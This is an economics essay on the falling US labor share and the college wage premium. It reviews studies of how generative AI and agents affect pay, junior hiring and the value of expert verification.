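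The labor share fell in other countries too. Karabarbounis finds that it fell in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, including China, India, Germany and Japan, and rose in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. In 27 countries with data from 1980 to 2019, the median fall was 6.7 points. In 57 countries since 1995, the median fall was 2.5 points, and the share rose in more than a quarter of them. Autor and Kausik find a slight rise in their eleven countries over a similar period, so the result depends on the choice of countries and data. All these figures end before generative AI, so something other than generative AI can lower the labor share by several points in many countries at once.

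### Explanations for the long decline

Karabarbounis organizes the possible causes with a formula for a firm that maximizes its profit. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, the formula is

labor share = (1 − α) / (μ × θ)

Here α is the weight of capital in production, μ is the price of the product divided by the cost of making one more unit, and θ is the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage. Automation raises α, market power over customers raises μ, and employers' power over workers raises θ. If α is 0.3, μ is 1.1 and θ is 1, the labor share is 63.6%, about what it was in 2000. An increase in any one of the three can lower it to 52.7%.

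| Situation | Labor | Cost of capital | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| Automation (α rises to 0.42) | 52.7% | 38.2% | 9.1% |
| Higher markups (μ rises to 1.33) | 52.7% | 22.6% | 24.7% |
| Weaker bargaining (θ rises to 1.21) | 52.7% | 27.3% | 20.0% |

If automation caused the decline in labor's share, firms should be spending a growing share of income on machines and software. If markups caused it, that share should shrink along with labor's, and profit should grow. National accounts don't separate profit from the ordinary cost of capital, so economists have to infer it from investment and interest rates, as Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman did in 2014. Investment and the capital stock had stayed roughly stable relative to output, which suggests that profit had grown. They attributed about half of the global decline to markups and the other half to cheaper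 capital goods.

Estimates of markups vary too much to settle how much they lowered the labor share. Karabarbounis and Neiman's method implies a rise of about six percentage points worldwide over four decades. In the simple formula, a rise from 10% to 16% lowers the labor share by 3.3 points. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimate that US markups rose from 20% to 60%, which would lower it by almost 15 points, more than the whole decline since 2000. Karabarbounis believes markups rose, but considers an increase that large implausible.

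Another version of this explanation is that dominant firms, which tend to have low labor shares, now account for more of the economy. But this doesn't prove that they have market power. If two research firms are in perfect competition, and one uses only analysts while the other uses only agents, the second will win customers from the first when agents improve. Concentration rises and the labor share falls, even though neither firm can charge more than its costs. Because customers can switch between firms in this way, capital and labor may be better substitutes in the whole economy than in any single firm, so the low elasticity estimates in the previous section may be too low for the economy as a whole.

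One explanation for the fall in labor's share is that capital goods have become cheaper. Computers and electronics, adjusted for quality, cost 52% less in 2021 than in 2001, while food cost 59% more. Firms use more equipment when it gets cheaper, but this lowers labor's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one, which economists still dispute. Low interest rates also made capital cheaper for decades, but they can't explain the latest fall because long-term rates have risen.

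In 2015 the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that the long-run rise in capital's share, after depreciation, came mainly from housing. If so, the labor share should hardly fall when housing is excluded. Among Karabarbounis's versions of the labor share, the one without housing has fallen least since 1946, but since 1996 it has fallen slightly faster than the one with housing. Housing therefore helps explain the postwar trend but not the decline since 2000.

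The labor share fell in China, India and Mexico, contrary to the simplest theory of globalization, which predicts that trade raises it in poor countries. The theory also predicts that trade lowers the labor share in rich countries, because they specialize in products that need a lot of capital. Trade may still have contributed to the falls in other ways, for example by making equipment cheaper everywhere.

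The labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining coverage stayed high, which suggests that weaker bargaining was not the main cause. Karabarbounis also cites studies of individual workplaces that find employers' power over wages declining. On the other side, the blogger econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the US share has recently fallen despite low unemployment. In most business cycles before 2000, low unemployment gave workers more bargaining power and a bigger share.

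Karabarbounis concludes that technology, including automation and its effects on the cost of capital and the structure of markets, is the most plausible cause of the decline, but acknowledges that economists have no consensus. The labor share fell in 16 of 20 US industries between 1987 and 2021, and nearly all of the national decline happened within industries, which fits automation well. The New York Fed economists find the same pattern for the years after the pandemic. A shift of output toward industries that employ few people can't explain the decline in either period.

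### Whether AI caused the latest fall

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argued in September 2026 that the productivity gains behind the falling share came mostly from sources other than AI (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and restrained hiring after firms overstaffed following the pandemic. Pay did not keep up, so the gains went into profit margins. Daco thinks the share could fall below 50%, but that AI has so far contributed only more concentration among large firms.

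*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), supports this timing. It finds that the pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effects on the labor market look small and mixed. According to the New York Fed post, the labor share's path since the pandemic is not unusual compared with earlier business cycles.

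Third-quarter figures, released after these analyses, showed productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Over four quarters it grew by 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.3% since the end of 2019. At corporations outside finance, productivity rose by 5.0% over the same four quarters and profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%, while labor cost per unit fell by 0.8%. Automation at large companies could produce this pattern, but so could prices rising faster than wages.

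*Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) quotes two economists who link the latest fall to AI. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union says that companies are shifting toward capital as they spend on AI, with most of the returns going to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING says that AI has raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither economist estimates how much of the decline they explain.

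A rough calculation suggests that agents can't explain all of the one-point fall in the labor share between the first and third quarters of 2026. One point is worth about $250 billion a year, as much as the salaries of over three million market research analysts. To cause the whole drop, agents would have had to take over that much work in six months, or hold down pay by about $1,500 a year for every employed American. Losses that large would be hard to reconcile with the small effects Carollo and colleagues found, although they did most of their analysis by June.

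Taxes may also account for part of the decline. The bureau's measure of output includes sales taxes and customs duties, which neither workers nor owners receive. Suppose a business sells goods for $100, of which $54 goes to workers and $8 to these taxes. If a new tariff adds $1 to the price, labor's share drops from 54% to 53.5%, but its share of output excluding these taxes stays at 58.7%. The economist Joel Prakken excludes these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) and finds no decline between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The bureau's share has fallen by another point since that quarter, so this result may already be out of date.

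Prakken still expects agents to lower the labor share because they are close substitutes for some workers and their price is falling quickly. He calls a falling labor share the surefire marker of agent adoption, which is too strong because many other things can lower it.

### Krugman's argument about investment

AI could also reduce demand for labor before agents replace anyone. In June 2026 Krugman doubted that AI would hurt labor badly, but by October he was much more pessimistic because of the scale of spending on data centers.

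*AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) argues that when the economy is near full employment, companies that borrow heavily for data centers compete with everyone else for funds. This drives up interest rates, which leads other firms to cancel projects. Higher rates affect buildings most. A $1 million building that lasts 40 years costs $25,000 a year in depreciation and, at 5% interest, $50,000 in financing. If the rate rises to 6%, the annual cost rises by 13%. For $1 million of chips that last four years, it rises by only 3%, so the AI companies keep buying.

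Data centers employ very few people. Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) gives the example of a center that costs $8.2 billion to build and needs 50 to 150 workers to run. The average American worker works with about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Krugman roughly estimates that this capital will employ ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses.

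Ten million is misleading as a count of job losses. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects most of the effect to come through wages, since people who can't find work in one place will compete for jobs in another. At $700,000 of capital per worker, $10 trillion is about 9% of the country's capital. In the task model, if the rest of the economy had 9% less capital and capital did 40% of the tasks, wages would be about 3.5% lower. Spread over several years, this would mean slower raises, which Krugman also considers the likely result.

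The comparison with the average worker's capital also has a weakness, because total fixed assets include houses, which employ almost nobody once built. Krugman lists housing construction among the industries hurt most by the AI boom. To the extent that data centers displace houses, the long-run loss of jobs is much smaller than his ratio implies, though people may pay more for housing.

Construction data support the claim that other investment is falling. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on factories fell by 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. Data center spending rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Even if AI caused the entire fall, each extra dollar spent on data centers displaced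 only about 50 cents of other investment. Some of the fall probably has other causes, such as weak demand for offices since the pandemic.

Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imported equipment. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI have reached an annual pace of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians add it as investment and subtract it as an import. Making it also uses few American workers or materials, which leaves more of both for other projects. But someone still has to pay for it. In the 1990s, foreign investors financed much of the technology boom, and other investment rose at the same time. Krugman finds no such inflow of foreign money now, and Furman observes that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, which is consistent with Krugman's finding.

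So far, the boom has slightly raised demand for labor. In Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, the data centers alone have raised GDP by 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Krugman's argument is compatible with this because it is mainly about the years after construction ends, when workers elsewhere have less capital than they would have had without the boom. It is therefore more relevant to future wages than to the record-low share of 2026.

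### Credentials and audiences in an aggregate share

The labor share combines all pay, whether it goes to a surgeon, a cashier or a chief executive, so it would not change if credentialed workers lost pay and other workers gained the same amount.

Industry data are only a little more informative. Karabarbounis finds that average labor shares fell between 1987–2003 and 2005–2021 by 6.1 points in professional and business services, 5.1 in health care and 3.1 in finance, compared with 11.6 in manufacturing. Industries that employ many credentialed workers were losing labor share well before agents arrived, though less than manufacturing was. But a hospital's payroll covers cleaners as well as doctors, so these figures can't isolate the pay of people with credentials.

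The labor share is even less useful for measuring income from audiences. If the writer of the trade newsletter incorporates, the income counts as labor income when taken as salary and as capital income when taken as dividends. If the writer is self-employed, works 1,000 hours and makes $100,000 after expenses, the bureau's method, at $37 an hour, assigns $37,000 to labor and $63,000 to capital. If agents then halve the writer's hours, the labor part falls to $18,500 and the capital part rises to $81,500, although the writer still makes $100,000 and nobody else has lost anything.

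## What has happened to pay in credentialed occupations

The labor share does not show what credentialed workers earn, so it can't be used to judge whether they are losing ground. Economists usually look first at the college wage premium, the gap in pay between college graduates and high school graduates. This is a crude measure for credentialed workers because it includes graduates whose jobs don't require a degree, but the data go back decades.

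In 1980, an American worker with a college degree earned about 39% more than one with a high school diploma. By 2000 the premium was 79%, according to *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025). It then stopped growing, and in 2023 it was slightly below its 2000 level. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) traces the rise to different causes for men and women. In the 1980s and 1990s, real earnings grew for male college graduates and fell for male high school graduates, while both groups of women gained, college graduates faster.

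### Why the premium stopped growing

Economists often describe the premium as the result of a race between education and technology. In simplified form,

log(college wage / high school wage) = technology − (1/σ) × log(college workers / high school workers)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. When the number of graduates grows faster than the number of other workers, graduates' relative wage falls, unless new technology raises demand for them.

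Graduates' share of the labor force grew from 31% in 2000 to 45% in January 2025, according to McKay. But the supply of graduates was also growing in the 1980s, when the premium rose, so it can't explain why the rise ended. Bengali and colleagues attribute most of the change to demand, saying that technology stopped raising demand for graduates as strongly as before and that firms found it easier to use high school graduates in their place. Online job ads fit this explanation. For each ad that didn't require a degree, there were 1.2 that did in 2010 and 0.6 in 2020, though some of that shift may reflect restaurants and warehouses starting to advertise online. Bengali told McKay that the pattern is too old to attribute to AI.

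*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) offers a reason demand slowed. In its model, graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers, but each technology becomes standardized as it ages, and eventually almost anyone can use it. The premium therefore depends on how many of the technologies in use are new.

A faster pace of invention raises demand for graduates only temporarily. Suppose graduates do 60% of the work with new technologies and 40% of the work with old ones. If the economy has ten of each, graduates do half of all the work. If inventors then produce twenty new technologies instead of ten, the graduates' share rises to 53%. Once those twenty have aged, the economy has twenty old technologies, and the share returns to 50% even if inventors keep producing twenty new ones.

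Using the text of patents and job ads, Hassan and colleagues find that technology creation sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. Given this history, their model produces a 32% rise in the college premium that starts to reverse in the 2010s. Data on new occupations are consistent with this result. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, technology-linked occupations that appeared between 2000 and 2018 pay a premium of about 9%, while those from the 1970s pay almost none.

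But this mechanism is too slow to explain the last few years. *New Technologies and the College Premium*, a 2025 draft, puts the rise in the college premium at 25 log points (hundredths of a logarithm). In its model, the premium falls halfway back to its long-run level by 2080, a decline of roughly 0.2 log points a year. Since 2022 the premium has fallen about six times as fast.

The model also makes AI's effect on the premium harder to predict. If graduates learn to use AI sooner than others, it should raise the premium at first, as computers did. If AI takes over graduates' tasks, the premium should fall.

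### The drop since 2022

The college wage premium fell between 2022 and 2026, according to a study by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín that uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. College graduates earned 87% more than high school graduates in 2022 and 78% more in 2026 (0.626 and 0.575 as differences in logarithms). If a high school graduate makes $50,000 in both years, the gap shrank from $43,500 to $38,850. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*.

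An analysis of supply and demand suggests that relative demand for graduates is falling, for the first sustained period in a series that starts in 1914. But this method attributes to demand any change in relative pay that supply does not explain. If employers had to raise pay for cooks and drivers because those workers were scarce after the pandemic, the result could look like lower relative demand for graduates.

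To estimate AI's part, the three economists compared wages across occupations with different AI exposure. By 2026, full exposure was associated with log wages 0.086 lower than no exposure. Graduates tend to work in more exposed occupations, and multiplying 0.086 by the gap in average exposure between graduates and other workers gives roughly 28% of the premium's decline. These figures imply a gap of about 0.17 on a scale from zero to one. In the $50,000 example, exposure would account for about $1,300 of the $4,650.

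The paper calls this result noncausal, and Cowen writes that he doesn't see AI as the driver, though he gives no argument. Even if AI caused all of the 28%, the other 72% would need a different explanation, and the premium would still have fallen to about 80%.

The estimated premium also depends on the data used. Bengali and colleagues, who used annual earnings from another part of the same survey, found that the premium rose slightly between the pandemic and 2023, to 71% after adjusting for age and race. Their figures can't be combined with the new ones in a single series.

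### Wages in exposed occupations

A more detailed study by the same three economists compares pay across occupations directly. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, look at American workers in knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, information and professional services. They use two sources:

- Official wage statistics from 2018 to 2025, covering 431 occupations in 37 industries.
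- Data from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and job ads, covering about 1.7 million combinations of firm, occupation and metropolitan area through June 2026.

These results rely on an exposure index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which rates how much of an occupation's work a large language model could speed up. A task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so (Meng and Chen, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The index describes what language models could do in principle. It doesn't record whether anyone uses AI, and it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that helps an analyst from an agent that replaces one. Most of the data also come from before agents could finish long tasks, so the results are at best indirect evidence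 about agentic automation.

Azar and colleagues compare how pay changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compare occupations within the same industry and year in the official data, and within the same firm and year in the Revelio data. A boom or slump across a whole firm therefore can't produce the Revelio result unless it hits the firm's exposed occupations harder. The comparisons also allow for changes in local labor markets and for how well each occupation suits remote work.

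The table gives the difference in pay between an occupation at the 10th percentile of exposure and one at the 90th, compared with 2022.

| Measure of pay | Latest year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official data | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job ads | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
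| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not statistically significant) |

Starting pay should fall before average pay, because firms can offer new analysts less without cutting current employees' salaries. For an analyst on the median salary of $76,950, a 4.9% loss would be about $3,800 a year.

All of these effects are relative. Suppose a research firm's event staff, who have low exposure, get raises of 9% after inflation while its analysts get 4%. The analysts count as having lost almost 5%, although they can buy more than before. The comparison also misses any effect of AI that both groups share.

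The size of the effect depends on statistical choices. Azar and colleagues find an average difference of 4.6% in the official data for 2023 to 2025, using weights that make the more and less exposed occupations more comparable. Without those weights, the effect shrinks to about 1.3% but is still statistically significant. The difference in the official data was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, than in 2025, so the data do not show a steady decline.

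The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Azar and colleagues also find a relative fall in pay in exposed occupations when they measure exposure using observed conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The fall remains when they compare groups within the same detailed occupation, city and year whose mix of specialties differed before ChatGPT, so a slump in a whole occupation, such as programming, can't explain it. But they can't exclude some other change that affected the more exposed specialties after 2022.

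A December 2025 version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, described its evidence as causal. The newer version has a more modest title and states most of its results as associations, which suits the design better.

Within the exposed occupations, workers whose profiles list generative AI skills start at 8–9% higher pay than otherwise similar workers. This fits the idea that fast learners benefit from a new technology, but people who list these skills may also be more capable in other ways.

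### Junior and senior positions

The wage losses are largest in junior positions. IESE Insight's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* attributes this to the drafting, summarizing and basic analysis that make up much of junior work. (Senior workers may also have protections that have little to do with how well AI performs.)

Azar and colleagues find lower relative pay among workers of all ages in junior positions, with the largest estimate for those over 40. In mid-level positions, the losses fall mainly on workers under 40. An experienced bookkeeper who never moved into management may therefore be more vulnerable than a 30-year-old manager.

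The 10.8% fall in starting pay across all positions is larger than the fall at any single rank (junior, mid-level or senior). This could happen if new jobs in exposed occupations shifted toward lower ranks, which would lower the average even if pay at each rank stayed the same. But such a shift would conflict with the evidence, discussed below, that firms are hiring fewer juniors. The gap may instead arise because the calculations use different samples and weights. Either way, the figures by rank are a better guide to how much less a firm pays for the same kind of position.

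### Fewer job changes and monopsony power

Azar and colleagues find no significant fall in employment in exposed occupations, but workers in those occupations have become less likely to leave their employers. Before ChatGPT, about 16 out of every 100 workers in the Revelio data left their employer each year, and about ten started another job within 90 days. Going from low to high exposure lowers the number who change jobs by 2.8 per 100. The number who leave and stay out of work barely changes.

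This matters because people often get raises by changing jobs or threatening to. Suppose an analyst earns $76,950 and brings in $90,000 for a research firm. A rival could offer $82,000 and still profit, so the firm has a reason to pay more. If rivals stop hiring analysts, the firm can skip raises without losing anyone, which can shift income from workers to owners even if no one is laid off. Economists call this monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay less because its workers have few other places to go.

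To measure this power, Azar and colleagues estimate how strongly departures respond to pay. On average, 1% higher pay reduces departures by about 2.3%. After ChatGPT the response weakened, most of all in the most exposed occupations. They convert it into a markdown, which is how far a worker's pay falls short of what the worker brings in, as a share of pay:

markdown = 1 / (2 × response of departures to pay)

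The formula makes it possible to calculate what employers would pay a worker who brings in $100,000 a year.

| Group of occupations | Response before | Response after | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 1.87 | 1.36 | $78,900 | $73,100 |
| Most exposed fifth | 5.16 | 2.95 | $91,200 | $85,500 |

The markdown grows by 75% in the most exposed fifth and by 38% in the least exposed fifth. The percentage increase is larger in the most exposed fifth because the markdown there was far smaller to begin with. In dollars the losses are almost equal, at $5,700 and $5,900, and as a share of pay the least exposed workers lose slightly more. If the formula is right, growing monopsony power could have lowered pay in general, but it doesn't explain why exposed workers fell behind the others.

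Azar and colleagues treat the formula as an illustration, since it ignores bargaining and much else about how firms set pay. The drop in job changes is stronger evidence that exposed workers have fewer outside options. It could have happened because employers need less of the work or because they have become choosier about whom they hire.

These explanations have different consequences for owners. If an analyst's report is worth less because an agent can write one for $52, competition may force the research firm to charge less, leaving its owners with no gain from the analyst's lower salary. If the report is worth as much as before but the analyst accepts lower pay because they can't find another job, the owners keep what the firm saves.

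### Fewer young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on employment, using payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other by the end, a gap of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and overall employment in the sample grew by 6%.

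Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from less hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to improve their own work.

Pay results from the payroll data conflict with those of Azar and colleagues. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. But starting pay for young hires showed no clear relation to exposure, and starting pay for older hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

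The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out bonuses and equity, which are large in many exposed occupations, and cover all industries instead of only knowledge-intensive services. But they show what firms actually pay, while Revelio estimates many starting wages from job ads, salary websites and other sources. However, pay in job ads also fell, and that finding doesn't depend on Revelio's estimates. Until someone applies the same comparison to both datasets, the 10.8% drop in starting pay is less certain than the fall in young workers' employment.

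Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) get closer to measuring actual use in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They searched almost 200 million job ads for positions that involve building generative AI into a firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such ad. Adopters made up 3.7% of the 281,000 firms and 16% of employment. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Most of the decline came from slower hiring.

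A firm that recruits AI specialists is more likely to be automating work than one that only employs people in jobs exposed to AI. But the decline in junior employment started only months after the release of ChatGPT, when models could do far less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for work they expected to automate later. If those firms were too optimistic, they may have to start hiring again. Some firms may have advertised for AI specialists because they were already reorganizing for other reasons, although the study finds no earlier divergence in junior employment.

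### Studies that find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, extends this result to early-career jobs, heavy users and occupations with flexible pay, so rigid Danish wages don't seem to be the whole explanation.

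This makes large early losses from AI use unlikely, but it does not rule out every way that AI could lower pay. For example, if chatbots make translation cheap, translators who don't use them will also earn less, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss that loss. The records also end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about agents.

Using public US data, Meng and Chen find that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by about 16% between 2022 and the end of 2025, relative to older workers and other industries. Young workers' employment in the same industries had similar relative declines of 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Young people may be the first to suffer when these industries hire less, whatever the reason.

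In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while recently their employment held steady. The latest decline is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. A separate household survey shows a decline of 12% through September 2026, but combining the data differently reduces it to 2%, which is not statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results also differ from national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in their payroll sample, but by only two in a large Census survey. The firms in their sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the research, traces the discrepancy mainly to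 education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey.

### Remote work, interest rates and degrees

Generative AI arrived soon after the spread of remote work and the steepest rise in interest rates in decades. Either of these earlier changes might explain why firms hire fewer young people for office jobs.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work is a likelier cause than AI of the fall in the junior share of new hires. It makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so experienced workers become more attractive to hire. The jobs that people can do at home are also largely the ones that language models can help with, and the correlation between occupations' rankings on the two measures is 0.77. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada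 and Australia. Taken separately, remote work and AI exposure each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations with low and high exposure. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI mostly disappears.

The timing supports their case. David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But as his title suggests, both explanations can be true, because remote work may have broken office jobs into written tasks that AI could later take over.

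Results differ in other data. Azar and colleagues' wage results barely change when they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table uses firms they could follow from 2018.

| Occupational differences they account for | Gap by June 2026, in percentage points |
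|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Lambert and Schindler's conclusion covers only the hiring of juniors relative to seniors up to 2025, so it is compatible with lower wages. The disagreement over junior hiring seems to come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a similar method and still find an effect of AI exposure in payroll records. AI exposure and working from home overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, and more occupations where they differ would help. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, rarely work at home but have fairly high AI exposure. In occupations like these, the payroll data also show slower growth in young workers' employment.

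Interest rates are a weaker explanation. They began to rise in March 2022, which fits the start of the decline, but they hit construction hardest, where AI exposure is low. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect overall employment but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. However, their test may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work, because it measures each occupation's sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries.

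Accounting for education cuts the estimated gap by about half, from −17.9 to −9.1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI is best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect, and −17.9 is closer to the truth. But if something else made young graduates less attractive to employers, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, −9.1 would be the better estimate.

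Separating the occupations by education weakens the case for a simple explanation based on credentials. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. Where more than 70% have degrees, it fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. None of these graduate occupations is in the least exposed fifth, so the data can't show how young graduates would have done in jobs with very little exposure.

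## Checking, licenses and liability: what may keep credentials valuable

In exposed occupations, starting pay has fallen much less for senior positions than for junior ones. One possible reason is that agents make experienced people more useful as checkers. An agent can write a market report for $52, but someone still has to find its mistakes and answer for any that reach the client.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly, because computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing. The cost of checking the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on the time of experienced people. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect that as output becomes cheap, rents will move to the people and firms that can verify it and take responsibility for it.

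### Two costs and four kinds of work

In the simplest version of the model, the two costs are

cost of automating a task = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost of checking it = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

A compiler can detect an error within milliseconds, but it can take years to find out that a venture capital investment was bad. The checker is responsible for the result all that time, so a check can be expensive even if the reading takes an hour. Experts can lower the cost by foreseeing problems instead of waiting for them, but they also charge more. If twice the experience halves the time a check takes and triples the hourly wage, the check costs 50% more.

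A firm uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person. It pays to have work checked when the price is within its budget, which depends on how much an error would cost. These two conditions divide work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues classify tasks rather than whole jobs, so the occupations in this table are rough illustrations.

| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person? | Check affordable? | Example |
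|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Bookkeeper, whose entries must match the bank statement |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Strategy consultant, whose advice may take years to fail |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Electrician, whose wiring an inspector can test in minutes |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Diplomat, who builds trust over many years |

Work may be automated even when it is hard to check. In the runaway risk zone, firms have a reason to use agents and skip the check, so a strategy consultant could lose work to an unsupervised agent. Experts keep their income where checking is affordable and errors are expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect this in health care, financial services and defense, where courts or regulators make failure costly.

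### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent drafts a contract for $2, an expert's check costs $40, and an undetected error costs the firm $5,000. If the expert catches every error, the check pays for itself when the probability of an error is above 40/5,000, or 0.8%. If the expert catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 1.6%. The $2 doesn't affect the decision, since the firm pays it either way.

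| Probability of an error | Cost per contract with a check | Expected cost without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $42 | $152 |
| 1% | $42 | $52 |
| 0.8% | $42 | $42 |
| 0.5% | $42 | $27 |
| 0.1% | $42 | $7 |

Agents may raise demand for the expert at first. If the expert used to write each contract in five hours for $200 and now checks an agent's draft in one hour, the cost per contract drops to $42. The expert gets more hours of work only if clients order more than five times as many contracts, which means total spending on contracts would have to grow by more than 5%. Once the agent's error rate falls below 0.8%, the firm stops paying for checks, no matter how many contracts clients order.

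In practice the decline would be more gradual, because some contracts are riskier than others. Suppose 1,000 draft contracts contain five errors on average, four of them in the 100 most unusual contracts. Checking those 100 costs $4,000 and avoids $20,000 in losses. Checking the other 900 costs $36,000 and avoids only $5,000. The expert would still check a tenth of the contracts, probably the hardest ones.

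The error rate also limits what the expert can charge. At 3%, the firm would pay up to $150 for a check, so an expert willing to do it for $40 could earn a rent of up to $110. At 1%, the most the expert could earn in rent is $10. And if many people can do the check, competition keeps the fee near $40 at any error rate. The prediction that rents will move to checkers therefore requires that checkers be scarce and that errors stay fairly common or very expensive. (If an error costs $500,000, a check is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.008%.)

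Liability law can change demand for experts without changing anyone's skill. If clients bear 90% of the damage from an error and can't recover it, the firm loses only $500 and will skip the check unless the error rate is above 8%.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

People become experts partly by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting gap the missing junior loop. In their model,

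yearly change in experience = practice on real work + simulated practice − depreciation rate × experience

If agents take over half of the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half. With wages unchanged, each check then costs twice as much, and the threshold in the contract example rises from 0.8% to 1.6%. But if experience depreciates by 5% a year, it falls by only about 20% in the first ten years.

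A firm has little incentive to solve this alone, because rivals can hire away the juniors it trains. Catalini and colleagues suggest that juniors practice in simulations, as law students do in mock trials, but they acknowledge that if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, an agent can learn the task from it too.

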